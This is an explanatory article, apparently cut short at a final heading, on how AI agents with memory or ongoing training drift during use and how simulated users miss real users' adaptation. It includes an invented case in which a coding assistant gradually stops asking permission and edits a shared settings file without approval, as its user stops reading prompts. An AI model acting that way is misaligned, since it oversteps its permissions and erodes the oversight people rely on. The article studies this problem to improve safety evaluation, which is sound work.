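# How real users adapt to AI agents, and what simulated deployments miss by leaving this out

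## The loop between an agent and its users

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file editor, a mailbox or a web browser, so that it can carry out tasks as well as write about them. Until recently, developers trained and tested the model, then released it with frozen weights (the numbers set by training), and it began every conversation with no memory of earlier ones. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the safety testing that fits this arrangement, in which a government institute examines a fixed model and the result stays valid until the developer ships an update.

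Many agents now change while people use them. Some have persistent memory, meaning notes, summaries or records that an agent carries from one session to later ones. Anthropic's documentation for its coding assistant, Claude Code, describes instruction files that the user writes and notes that the assistant writes from the user's corrections and preferences, both of which load at the start of every conversation. Developers also update the model's weights using a training signal collected from use, such as ratings, edits, acceptances, or whether people keep coming back. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on live use and produces a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every five hours.

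The general term for this is continual learning. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues classify it by where the change occurs: in the text of the current session, in external memory that persists after the session, or in the weights. They represent an agent's internal state at any moment as z, and its reply to an input x as a sample from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system, z never changes, so the same question has the same distribution of answers in March as in January. In a learning system, z depends on everything that has happened in between, including what users did.

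Most of that movement is welcome, as when an assistant picks up a team's naming conventions. Value drift is a lasting change in what an agent tends to pursue or permit, arising during use, that its developer did not intend. A coding agent that used to ask before deleting files and no longer does has drifted, whether or not it "has" values in any deep sense. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people whose employers reward billable hours, who can become less honest about how they spend their time. The change may also be hard to spot because, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), it can unfold over hundreds or thousands of interactions with no detectable anomaly in any one of them.

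### Why researchers compress months of use into a short run

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard to study drift the obvious way, by following real people and their agents for a year. The controlled trials it cites last between three and twelve weeks, and participants drop out of long ones. People who know that researchers are logging their conversations may use a chatbot differently. Records of ordinary use avoid that problem, but private companies own most of them.

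Some experiments would also be wrong to run on people. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) examines how an assistant with memory supports someone through a mental health crisis. It builds personas from real users' chat logs, lets a history of everyday conversation accumulate, and then introduces the crisis. Developers also have a practical reason to use simulation, since they want an answer before release, when the months of memory do not exist yet.

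A simulated deployment imitates an AI system's use after release, with either invented users or recorded conversations. A second language model typically plays the invented users, and the simulation runs as fast as the computers allow. *Agent Drift* (2026), for instance, covers 847 simulated workflows. Detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions and then accelerated, with the stability score falling by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at the start and by 0.19 points between interactions 300 and 400. Other simulations, cited in the *Systematic Survey*, found significant divergence at about 1,000 interactions, a figure that is reliable only as an order of magnitude. The two results use different measures, so they don't contradict each other. Both describe simulated agents, and neither measures what deployed agents do.

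A laboratory can easily fill a memory store with as many entries as a real one would hold. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* identifies reproducing the causal chains between those entries as much harder. In these chains, an earlier entry affects how an exchange with the user goes, and that exchange leads to a new entry, so the user's behavior is part of the chain.

### One turn of the loop

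In an invented example, a programmer starts using a coding assistant that asks her before changing anything outside the file she has open. For the first two weeks, she reads each proposed change before approving it. By the third week, she has approved about forty changes, nothing has gone wrong, and the questions annoy her. Her requests get shorter. She stops explaining which parts of the project are delicate and sometimes adds "just do it".

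The assistant notes in its memory that this user prefers fewer questions, and it asks less often. But she used to look at the code when it asked, so she now checks less. She accepts more changes without reading them, and these are recorded the same way as changes she examined and liked. If the assistant's developer trains on acceptances, the unread ones enter the training signal too. In the eighth week, without asking, the assistant edits a settings file that three other teams depend on.

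Nobody decided that it should. Each step was a sensible response to the one before, and the assistant's note was even accurate. In this loop, the agent's behaviour changes the user's habits, which change what she types, approves and overlooks. These leave traces in memory or training data, which in turn change the agent's behaviour. The link from memory back to behaviour has experimental support. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that stored traits such as impatience shifted agents' tool settings where the traits did not apply. "How people change as they use AI systems" examines whether real users' habits change as this programmer's did.

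In co-adaptation, the user and the agent adjust to each other. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) write in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a user's past behaviour helps to create the version of the chatbot she faces, so the system at interaction 500 is meaningfully different from the one at interaction 10.

Researchers have rarely observed this. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found mutual adaptation in seven. Twenty-three used a single-encounter design in which nobody adapts, and only eleven observed people and systems beyond one episode. The paper's model separates a fast loop of observing and intervening from a slow loop of evaluating and adapting. In the invented case, the confirmation question and its answer belong to the fast loop, while the growing notes and fading attention belong to the slow one. A short test can reproduce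 the fast loop quite well but miss the slow loop entirely.

### Static, scripted and responsive users

Simulated users differ in how much of the slow loop they contain.

A static user has the same goals, habits and trust in every session. *TellOnce* (2026), which tests whether coding agents learn from corrections, uses three fixed profiles of this kind in its main personalisation experiments. Each profile lists how the user wants the agent to behave, under which conditions and with which exceptions. The agent never sees the profile, only the simulated user's feedback. A static user can still react to what the agent has just done and correct it. But a static version of the programmer would read the four-hundredth confirmation request as carefully as the first, because the agent's behaviour doesn't affect her habits. Every later link in the loop then depends on input from someone who doesn't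 change. She never tires of the agent, though the agent may still drift as its own notes pile up.

A scripted user changes over time along a path fixed in advance, whatever the agent does. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Each life event, such as a promotion, has a 15 per cent chance of changing a connected set of two to five preferences. The model being tested must then identify which response suits the user now. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) likewise simulates weeks to months of sessions in which, for example, a user gradually loses interest in a favourite film director. This design is sound for testing whether a model keeps up with a changing person, but a scripted user, like a static one, doesn't react to the agent. A scripted version of the programmer would turn impatient in week three even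 if the assistant had never asked her a question.

A responsive user's later habits, trust or requests depend on how the agent has behaved. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) simulates a counselling client. After each remark from the counsellor, the program determines whether the remark addressed something that motivates this client, updates a readiness variable, moves the client between stages of change if warranted, selects an action, and then writes the reply. In *KnowSim* (2026), what the assistant explains becomes part of what the simulated user knows, which affects what the user does next.

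These designs let the simulated user react to the agent, but the researcher has to decide how strongly, and that number may be a guess. A simulated programmer who loses patience after five questions would produce alarming drift that real programmers might never cause, and would mislead a researcher more than one whose behaviour never changes. The simulated counselling client also has a fixed number of conversational turns, which is very different from attention fading over eight weeks.

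### Change that would have happened anyway

If the programmer's requests did get shorter in week three, the agent may have worn her down, or she may have had a deadline, a new job, or holidays starting the following week. The agent's memory would hold the same terse messages in each case, but the agent's behaviour would have caused them only in the first.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a change in an agent's inputs can be mistaken for a change in the agent. The researchers ran an email agent through 1,867 real messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, dating from January 2000 to August 2001. Safety violations accumulated over the months, but they also rose in a version of the agent with no memory, so the buildup of memory can't explain the whole trend. The emails had also become more numerous and more sensitive as Enron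 approached collapse.

To correct for this, they froze the agent's memory at several points, gave each frozen copy the same set of test inputs, and compared the answers with those of the memoryless agent. Measured this way, memory did raise the rate of violations, and the rate rose further as the memory grew. Holding the input fixed separates the effect of memory from the effect of changing input. However, the experiment cannot measure any influence the agent might have on its correspondents, because they wrote their emails twenty years before the agent read them.

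Users' preferences can also change substantially for reasons unrelated to the agent. To set how quickly their scripted users change, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about their preferences before and after events the participants had planned. After 17.5 per cent of the 470 events, two to five of six related preferences had shifted by at least three points on a seven-point scale. A drift experiment that ignored such shifts would wrongly attribute them to the agent.

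Timing alone can't establish whether an agent caused a change in its user. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be turning to it because they are isolated, or both. The change an assistant causes in a programmer is the difference between how the programmer behaves with it and how the same programmer, with the same deadline, would have behaved with an assistant that acted differently. A scripted user can be given the same deadline but won't react to how the assistant acts, so measuring the difference requires a real user or a simulated one that responds to the assistant.

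### Feedback that amplifies and feedback that damps

Adding the user's response can make drift worse, but it does not always do so. In the invented case, fewer questions led to less checking, which led to more acceptances and even fewer questions. This is amplifying feedback, in which the user's response pushes the agent further in the direction it was already moving. *MemEvoBench* (2026) deliberately creates this with simulated feedback that reinforces some of the agent's behaviour more than the rest, which drives its memory towards unsafe patterns.

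Week nine could go differently. The three other teams complain, and the programmer tells the assistant never to touch shared settings without asking, then reads every change for a month. The assistant stores her correction in the same memory as her earlier impatience. This is damping feedback, which pushes the agent back. She might also stop giving the assistant that kind of work, or stop using it. Simulated users are bad at walking away. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared real and simulated customers in 2,790 real sales conversations and found that real non-buyers put the agent off and went silent, while their simulated counterparts asked about the price. Pacchiardi and colleagues also allow that a reactive environment can either steady a learning system or hold it in a bad pattern by rewarding the outputs typical of that pattern.

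Suppose an agent drifts by an amount d when its user never changes. If the user reacts to that drift, the reaction pushes the agent by a further g × d, the reaction to this push adds g² × d, and so on. For g between −1 and 1, the total drift is d / (1 − g), which is twice d when g is 0.5 and two thirds of d when g is −0.5. If g is 1 or above, the drift keeps growing. An experiment with a static user sets g to zero and so measures only d. Real reactions will be less regular, since someone may ignore nine small oversteps and object strongly to the tenth. The theory of performative prediction, covered in "The mathematics of a model that changes its own data", treats the problem rigorously.

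Even this crude model shows when leaving out users' reactions matters. If g is 0.1, the full drift is about 11 per cent larger than the drift measured in the static run, a difference that would change few decisions. If g is larger but the same for every design tested, the static run underestimates each drift but still ranks the designs correctly. The ranking can be wrong when designs provoke different reactions. Suppose one assistant drifts by 10 units with a static user and another by 12, so the first looks safer. If the first asks so many questions that its users stop reading, and g is 0.5, its drift in use is 20. If users of the second do not change at all, its drift stays at 12, so it is the safer assistant even though the static results favoured the first.

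Removing the user's response from a drift experiment may change its conclusions or only its details. That depends on how strongly and in which direction real people react to an agent's behaviour, and on whether they react differently to the designs a developer is choosing between.

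## What simulated users reproduce and what they hold fixed

A user simulator is a language model instructed to play a person. The instructions usually contain a persona (say, a retired teacher who writes short messages), a goal (return a pair of shoes) and some facts that the agent needs but isn't given, such as the reason for the return. After each message from the agent, a program passes the conversation so far to the simulator, which writes the next reply. The conversation ends when the simulated user achieves the goal, gives up or reaches a turn limit.

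The hidden facts matter because an agent that knew everything the user knew could finish the task without talking to her, as Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, point out. They treat the user's reply at turn t as a sample from a probability distribution:

yₜ ~ π(· | I, S, Hₜ₋₁)

Here, I is the information the user has, including her goal and background, S is her writing style, and Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far. The most detailed of these simulated users have more than 25 style traits, such as message length, grammar and how they give feedback.

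Within a conversation, only H changes, so the agent can affect the user only through H. Each new session starts with an empty H. A static user's I and S stay the same between sessions, while a scripted user's change on a schedule the researcher sets. A responsive user's I or S must depend on what the agent did in earlier sessions.

### Simulated customers and real ones

*τ-bench* (2024) is a test of customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer. The agent can search and change a database of orders or flights, and must follow the company's policies. A program counts the attempt as a success if the database ends in the right state and the agent has told the customer what she needed to know. The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and two research groups have tried them with people playing the customer.

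In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded on 67.0 per cent of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and on 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who saw a 9-point gain would normally conclude that the agent had improved.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, so the average simulated success rate was 50 per cent by design. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time overall, but agreement with the simulation was much worse at individual levels. The agent succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time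 on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 per cent.

Some of that mismatch is probably due to chance in how tasks were sorted, since a task that the agent gets right one time in five will still fail five runs in a row about a third of the time. But this can't explain why the mismatch differed between groups of people. Across the levels, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, 39.4 per cent of the time compared with 50.6 per cent for the first. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

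*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, of 451 people and 31 simulators on all 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulated customers were more cooperative and tended to give more details at once. About 29 per cent of people's messages were short and 15 per cent were polite, compared with 1 per cent and 49 per cent of GPT-4o's. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to accuse the agent of something, while simulated customers more often dropped the point and politely tried another approach. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers.

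The measure of pushback is crude because it counts words and phrases across the whole conversation without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. The participants were also playing a role, and someone trying to rebook their own flight might be much angrier.

For an agent with memory, these simulated customers' lack of pushback may matter more than the inflated success rate. An agent that learned from them would store polite, complete requests and few complaints, so it would miss much of the damping feedback that real customers provide.

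The simulators also tended to rate the agent more favorably. When GPT-5.1 and the human participants rated the same conversations, on scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1 scored the agent 1.11 points higher for seeming human and 0.83 points higher for whether the customer would use it again, but slightly lower for whether it had completed the task. The error about reuse is a particular problem for studies of drift, because people who stop using an agent also stop contributing to its training data, while simulated customers who are too willing to return would go on contributing.

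More capable models aren't reliably better at playing customers, and describing the problem to a model did not solve it. Zhou and colleagues added their findings to one simulator's persona and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People compared with other people score 92.7. Training may work better than instructions. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a user model to show 13 behaviours seen in real users, such as keeping criteria to themselves, changing their requirements partway through and not cooperating when the agent asks for clarification. These behaviours would make simulated conversations harder in realistic ways, but none requires the user to remember a previous conversation.

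### Replaying a programmer's session with a new agent

Recordings of real sessions avoid invented politeness, but a researcher can't simply resend the recorded messages to a new agent. A programmer's complaint that the agent committed her code too early, for example, makes no sense to an agent that waited.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, November 2026) handles this by building an intent model from each recording. The model lists what the programmer wanted, the criteria by which she accepted or rejected the work, and the conditions under which she raised or dropped each request. For instance, she might want a bug fixed, reject any fix that skips the failing test, and ask for a new test only once a feature exists. After each turn by the new agent, the simulator checks what the agent did against these criteria and conditions, marks each intent as blocked, open, raised, dropped or abandoned,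 and writes a reply in the programmer's style. The replay stops when she has nothing left to pursue or no intent has changed status for several turns.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 89 recorded sessions. A recording shows which actions the programmer objected to, though not how she would have answered a different agent. So they replayed each session with one agent told to repeat those actions and another told to avoid them. A faithful simulated user should make things easier for the agent that avoids them. An agent's score is the percentage of goals met multiplied by (n + 1)/(m + 1), where n is the number of follow-up messages the real programmer sent and m is the number the simulated one sent. An agent that meets 80 per cent of the goals but needs nine follow-ups where the real programmer sent four scores 40.

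With the SWE-WhatIf simulator, the agent that avoided the objectionable actions won 66.3 per cent of the comparisons, where 50 per cent is chance. With three rival simulators, the same agent won between 50.6 and 55.6 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. One rival could change the timing of the programmer's recorded messages, but not their content or order. In 96 per cent of its replays, it let the agent continue at least once where the real programmer had stepped in.

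Sixteen programmers read replays of their own sessions and marked 49 per cent of the simulated messages as sounding like them and 13 per cent as not like them. This is good evidence that a simulated user can respond plausibly to an agent's actions, though the test can't confirm that the real programmer would have written those replies.

The test shows adaptation to an agent's actions within a session, but not changes of habit over months. Every replay starts from the same intent model, so the simulated programmer responds to an agent that has behaved well for fifty sessions as she would to a new one. She also reads every tool call and its result, whereas a real user, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, may only skim them. In the invented case from the first section, the settings file changed because the programmer had stopped reading. A replay of that case with this simulator would replace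 her with a programmer who reads everything.

The simulator's messages also became less similar to the real programmer's over even a short run. On a 100-point similarity scale, it scored 53.2 when it wrote one reply and 44.9 when it wrote three in a row, because the later replies built on its own earlier ones. Such errors could accumulate over far more replies in a simulation of several months.

### Simulated lives that last for months

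Most simulators cover only a few sessions, according to Mitchell and colleagues, and longer runs tend to become unrealistic. Some designs attempt to simulate weeks or months, and they differ widely in what can change the simulated user.

*From Recall to Forgetting* introduces Memora, a memory test in which nothing the tested agent does can change the simulated users. The longest version gives each of ten invented professionals an average of 1,991 sessions over three months, or about 22 a day. A program first decides when each preference, activity and goal will appear, change or lapse. Language models then write the conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and three other models check them. If any of the three finds a problem, such as a personal detail that wasn't in the plan, the conversation goes back for another attempt. These checks would therefore remove any change in a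 user that the program had not planned. The tested agent receives the history only once it is finished, then answers questions about it.

*LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) gives simulated users more freedom. Their requests arise from their profiles, recent experiences and surroundings, including the time, the weather and a route based on real people's movements. During a conversation, they keep track of what the assistant has told them, react badly if it repeats itself, take on an emotion and decide whether to continue.

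Between conversations, the simulated user does not adapt to the assistant. Her long-term preferences stay the same, and the chance of a new event that might bring her back depends on how long it has been since the last one. She is therefore as likely to return to an assistant that let her down the day before as to one that helped her. For the long-horizon test, Duan and colleagues generated the conversation histories, of up to ten events, with a different assistant, so the assistant being tested had no effect on the history it starts from.

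The characters in *E²Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) change more than any of these. Ten of them live through 60 days, each divided into six time slots. Every character has goals, plans, interests, knowledge and opinions of the others. An action can succeed or fail, its outcome changes the shared world, and characters who learn of it revise their plans. A researcher whose experiment goes wrong may rerun it the next day, while a colleague who hasn't heard about the failure carries on as before. The characters' backgrounds, personalities, habits and long-term aspirations stay fixed.

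These characters respond to events and to one another, but the experiment contains no assistant for them to get used to. Their habits are among the fixed attributes, even though habits changed most in the programmer's case. The experiment's scores measure whether the invented lives are coherent, not whether they resemble real ones.

E²Sim also shows what goes wrong when a language model invents two months of someone's life. Gong and colleagues tried four simpler methods that prompted a model to write the characters' days directly. Between 60.5 and 73.5 per cent of the resulting actions were near-duplicates, compared with 22.3 per cent in E²Sim. The model also tended to write outcomes in which things went well, so their program generates several possible outcomes and picks one at random. When they removed the random choice, the share of actions that did not turn out as the character intended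 fell from 49 to 19 per cent. They ran each version only once, so the exact figures may not replicate. Still, an agent whose simulated users repeat themselves and rarely suffer setbacks would accumulate strange memories, and a researcher could mistake the effect of those memories for the ordinary effect of long use.

*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses a static user. It tests whether an agent asks about a preference that won't matter until a later session, such as a user's rule of declining invitations to crowded events. Each of 20 personas has a fixed set of such rules, 284 in all. One language model plays the user, and when the agent asks about a rule, the program supplies a prepared answer. The paper states that this user has no persistent preference state. In one condition, the agent is told to ask one such question in every session, for an average of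 28 sessions per persona. The simulated user never becomes irritated, and its answers are as helpful in the last session as in the first.

The omission probably does little harm to the main finding. Agents that were given the relevant rule acted correctly in 82.5 to 96.7 per cent of later tasks, but agents left to themselves did so in only 15.0 to 23.7 per cent. Encouraging agents to ask, or telling them to ask in every session, added at most 11.9 points. Six of the eight models hardly ever asked when they were only encouraged to. Seven of the eight asked when told to do so in every session, but only 6 to 10 per cent of their questions matched one of the user's rules. Users who lost patience would be unlikely to make these questions more useful.

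Using the same test to decide how often an agent should ask would do harm. Wu and colleagues include a penalty for asking in their formula for an agent's value, but their main score is only the share of later tasks that the agent gets right, so an extra question doesn't lower it. Real users might stop reading the questions if the agent asks too many.

### Where the numbers in *Agent Drift* come from

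*Agent Drift* deals more directly with change over months than any of these simulations, but its figures are the easiest to misread because they are projections from modelling assumptions. The paper models multi-agent systems with the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and simulation parameters determine which answers count as correct.

Several of the paper's results therefore follow from how the author set up the model. In the simulation, drift begins after a median of 73 interactions and later accelerates, task success falls from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent (which the paper reports as a 42 per cent reduction), and combining three remedies reduces drift by 81.5 per cent. The claim that tests of fewer than 50 turns catch only 25 per cent of eventual drift also follows from the setup. It might be true of real agents, but this simulation is not evidence that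 it is.

The paper reports that people have to intervene 0.98 times per task in drifted systems and 0.31 times in stable ones, but part of this difference follows from how it defines the two groups. It classifies systems as stable or drifted using an index with twelve components, one of which is how often people have to intervene.

The wording makes these points easy to miss. The methods section describes simulated workflows covering the equivalent of 3 to 18 months, but the discussion of limitations refers to "our longest observation windows" of 18 months and to data from enterprise applications in financial services. A reader who sees the 42 per cent figure on its own could easily mistake it for a measurement of working systems.

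Users have only a small role in the model. They approve high-stakes decisions and step in when something needs correcting, but the paper describes no change in their habits or trust. It also has them intervene three times as often once a system has drifted, which in effect assumes that they notice the drift. If real overseers check less as they grow used to an agent, interventions could stay level or even fall while the drift continues, and a company that relies on interventions as a warning sign would miss the problem.

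### Why researchers use simulated users anyway

The most obvious reason to simulate users is cost. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 to collect 909 conversations between people and AI assistants, which averaged more than 20 minutes each. Simulated users cost less than 3 per cent as much as human evaluation. When the simulators had detailed profiles, ratings from their conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.77 for maths tutoring and 0.70 for writing documents, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Without profiles, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.55. These results somewhat overstate how well the simulators match people, because the profiles came from recorded conversations with the same people being imitated, and the correlations compare averages over groups of conversations. The correlations are still high enough to be useful for choosing between assistants.

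Other comparisons had similar results. Kim and colleagues used their replays to rank five models as coding agents, and the order matched a public ranking based on real users' sessions, except that the bottom two were swapped. *UserArena* (2026), which compares simulated shoppers with long records of real ones, found that its best simulator came closest to reproducing the effect of a policy in the live service. Simulated users can evidently get a comparison right even when they don't closely resemble people. But both results concern behaviour over a fairly short period, and *UserArena* leaves preferences that change across sessions to future work.

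Repeatability is a stronger argument for anyone studying drift. A researcher can rerun a simulated programmer's first week with the same project, deadline and temperament and change only the assistant, which is impossible with a real programmer. The comparison shows the assistant's effect on the user only if the simulation allows the user to change. "Experiments that can measure the effect of user adaptation" covers ways to build such users.

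Simulation also spares people from harm. Mitchell and colleagues cite simulations of chatbots that flatter their users or reinforce delusional beliefs. They also note that a simulator is unlikely to reveal a risk that is missing from its training data. If people are developing new habits around agents that have existed for only a year or two, a language model trained mostly on older text may not imitate those habits.

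Zhou and colleagues suggest that researchers use simulators to compare agents broadly, have people complete a smaller set of the same tasks, and report whether the ranking holds. For customer service, the smaller set might take an afternoon. Checking a claim about drift over months would require people who had been using the agent for months.

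## How people change as they use AI systems

Companies that run AI agents keep detailed records of people who have used them for months. These records are weaker evidence of individual change than their size suggests, because the people still using a product after several months are rarely representative of those who started. Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning people to use particular products, but those on AI assistants have mostly lasted weeks. People also change some behaviours faster than others. Someone can stop reading permission requests within an afternoon and still phrase her questions the same way six months later.

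### Watching the agent less closely

Claude Code's original settings required users to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users could switch to full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, and could interrupt it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience, all of whom signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

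More experienced people also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, because she can refuse the next one. Once she stops approving each step, she has to interrupt when something goes wrong. If that is right, the programmer in the invented case might have stopped answering questions but still watched the work and caught the change to the settings file.

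Experienced users' extra interruptions are weaker evidence of close monitoring than they seem. Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason and found that users were supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of them. Another 17 per cent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7 per cent from users who already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in only about 3 per cent of turns. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely users watch. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Either a better agent or more relaxed users could explain that fall.

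Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts they still answer. That proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless and approving them is correct. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't agree to everything. They seem to give a plan more thought than the hundredth request to run a command.

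Many people also write rules that let some commands run without asking them first. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A rule stays in force until the user removes it, so one she wrote while tired still applies after she has rested.

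To find out how closely people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

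The drop looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a signal as it repeats. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare testers who saw it early with different testers who saw it late. The comparison is fair if the command's timing was random, but Anthropic does not say whether it was. People who click through prompts without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start.

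Hired testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users, but knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the figures to argue for a product change, in which an automatic check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands would replace most permission prompts by default. Its February study had likewise advised against requiring people to approve every action. The figures may well be accurate, but a company launching a different product might have chosen to measure something else.

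Taken at face value, the figures imply that, for estimating harm, giving a simulated user a realistic level of attention matters far more than making that attention decline. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous commands. Users who have just started let 83 of them through, and users who have already answered 50 prompts let 95 through. A simulated user who refused 17 per cent throughout would therefore understate the harm at the end of a session by about an eighth, while one who read every command carefully would miss almost all of it.

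The decline in refusals matters more for an agent that learns from its users. Refusals fall from 17 to 5 per hundred, so the agent loses about 70 per cent of the corrections it would have received. A static user who kept refusing at the early rate would add more than three times as many refusals to the agent's memory as a tired user does.

The decline is also fast enough that, if it is genuine, a test of real people working through 60 prompts in an afternoon would detect it. The figures don't show whether attention recovers overnight or starts a little lower each day. If it starts lower each day, a one-day test would miss most of the eventual change. Someone who rarely reads the agent's work may also get worse at judging it, a possibility that "The mathematics of a model that changes its own data" models formally.

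### What people ask for

The invented programmer's requests became shorter and less informative over three weeks. The largest study of individual users found much smaller changes, and the main change was in the opposite direction.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that each person's record would start close to their first conversation. Most people use a chatbot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained few regular users. To include more of them, the researchers picked about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more who were active on 50 days or more. They then split each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last.

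Messages became 6 to 10 per cent more complex, measured by average sentence length. The share of tasks that users completed rose by 0 to 2 per cent. The number of different kinds of task each person attempted fell by roughly 10 to 30 per cent as people settled into the uses they preferred, and Hicke and Tomlinson call user habits "overwhelmingly sticky".

Hicke and Tomlinson cite a study of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, in which Zhu and colleagues concluded that people's patterns of expression form in their first three to five conversations. If so, a simulated user with a fixed writing style would be wrong about the first week but roughly right after that, which is a fairly small error for a drift experiment that runs for months.

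These results have several limits. The study largely measured sentence length and type of task, which don't show whether someone checks an answer. Its measure of completed tasks is shaky, because two human judges agreed on only 62 per cent of a test sample, and the researchers treat it as a sign of how concrete the task was. The narrowing of uses also did not appear in WildChat, where light and moderate users explored more over time. Averages can also hide changes in individual users. If half the users came to trust the chatbot more and half came to trust it less, the average might not change, although an agent with a separate memory for each user would drift in two directions.

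### New people in the average

Hicke and Tomlinson also drew about 1,000 conversations at random from each day of the six months, regardless of user. This sample changed about three times as much as individual users did. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 per cent of tasks, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1 to 11.6 per cent. Anyone who saw only these totals would reasonably conclude that people were learning to do more with the chatbot.

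Most of the change came from new users. The researchers took people who were active on only one to four days, and so had little time to learn, and grouped them by when they joined. Those who joined later behaved differently from those who joined earlier, in the same direction as the overall trend. This is a composition effect, a change in average user behaviour caused by different people joining or leaving, which can occur even if no individual changes.

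Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the change within individuals. Heavy users wrote more complex messages and brought more professional work from their first conversations, so these differences did not come from practice.

That finding casts doubt on the rise in auto-approval among Claude Code users, because the February study compares people by how many sessions they have completed. Everyone in the comparison signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026. A person had to average about five sessions every day to reach 750 in that time. The study therefore compares new users, who include everyone who tried the tool, with a small group of enthusiasts who reached 750 sessions.

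A hypothetical example shows how much this could explain. Suppose 80 per cent of new users auto-approve in 14 per cent of their sessions and soon give up the tool, while the other 20 per cent do so in 44 per cent and stay. The average for new users is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 44, or 20 per cent. By the 750th session only the second group is left, so the average is 44 per cent. The chart would show auto-approval more than doubling with experience, even though nobody had changed their habits. Real users have probably changed somewhat, since people learn a product's settings, but the published curve is consistent with anything from no learning to a great deal of it.

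A changing mix of users can hide changes in individual behavior as well as create the appearance of them. Anthropic found that the longest turns in Claude Code, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that the decline may reflect an influx of new users, as the user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday to more tightly defined work. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds throughout, but existing users could have been handing over steadily longer tasks while a stream of cautious beginners kept the median steady.

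Whether it matters if individuals change their habits or other people replace them depends on how the agent learns. If a developer trains one model on everybody's ratings, either kind of change alters the data. An agent with its own memory of one person is affected only by what that person does. A researcher could reproduce the effects of a changing mix of users quite well by having different static users join and leave on a realistic schedule. This stops working if the agent's behaviour drives some of them away, because the simulated users would then have to decide whether to stay.

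### Handing over tasks and personal details

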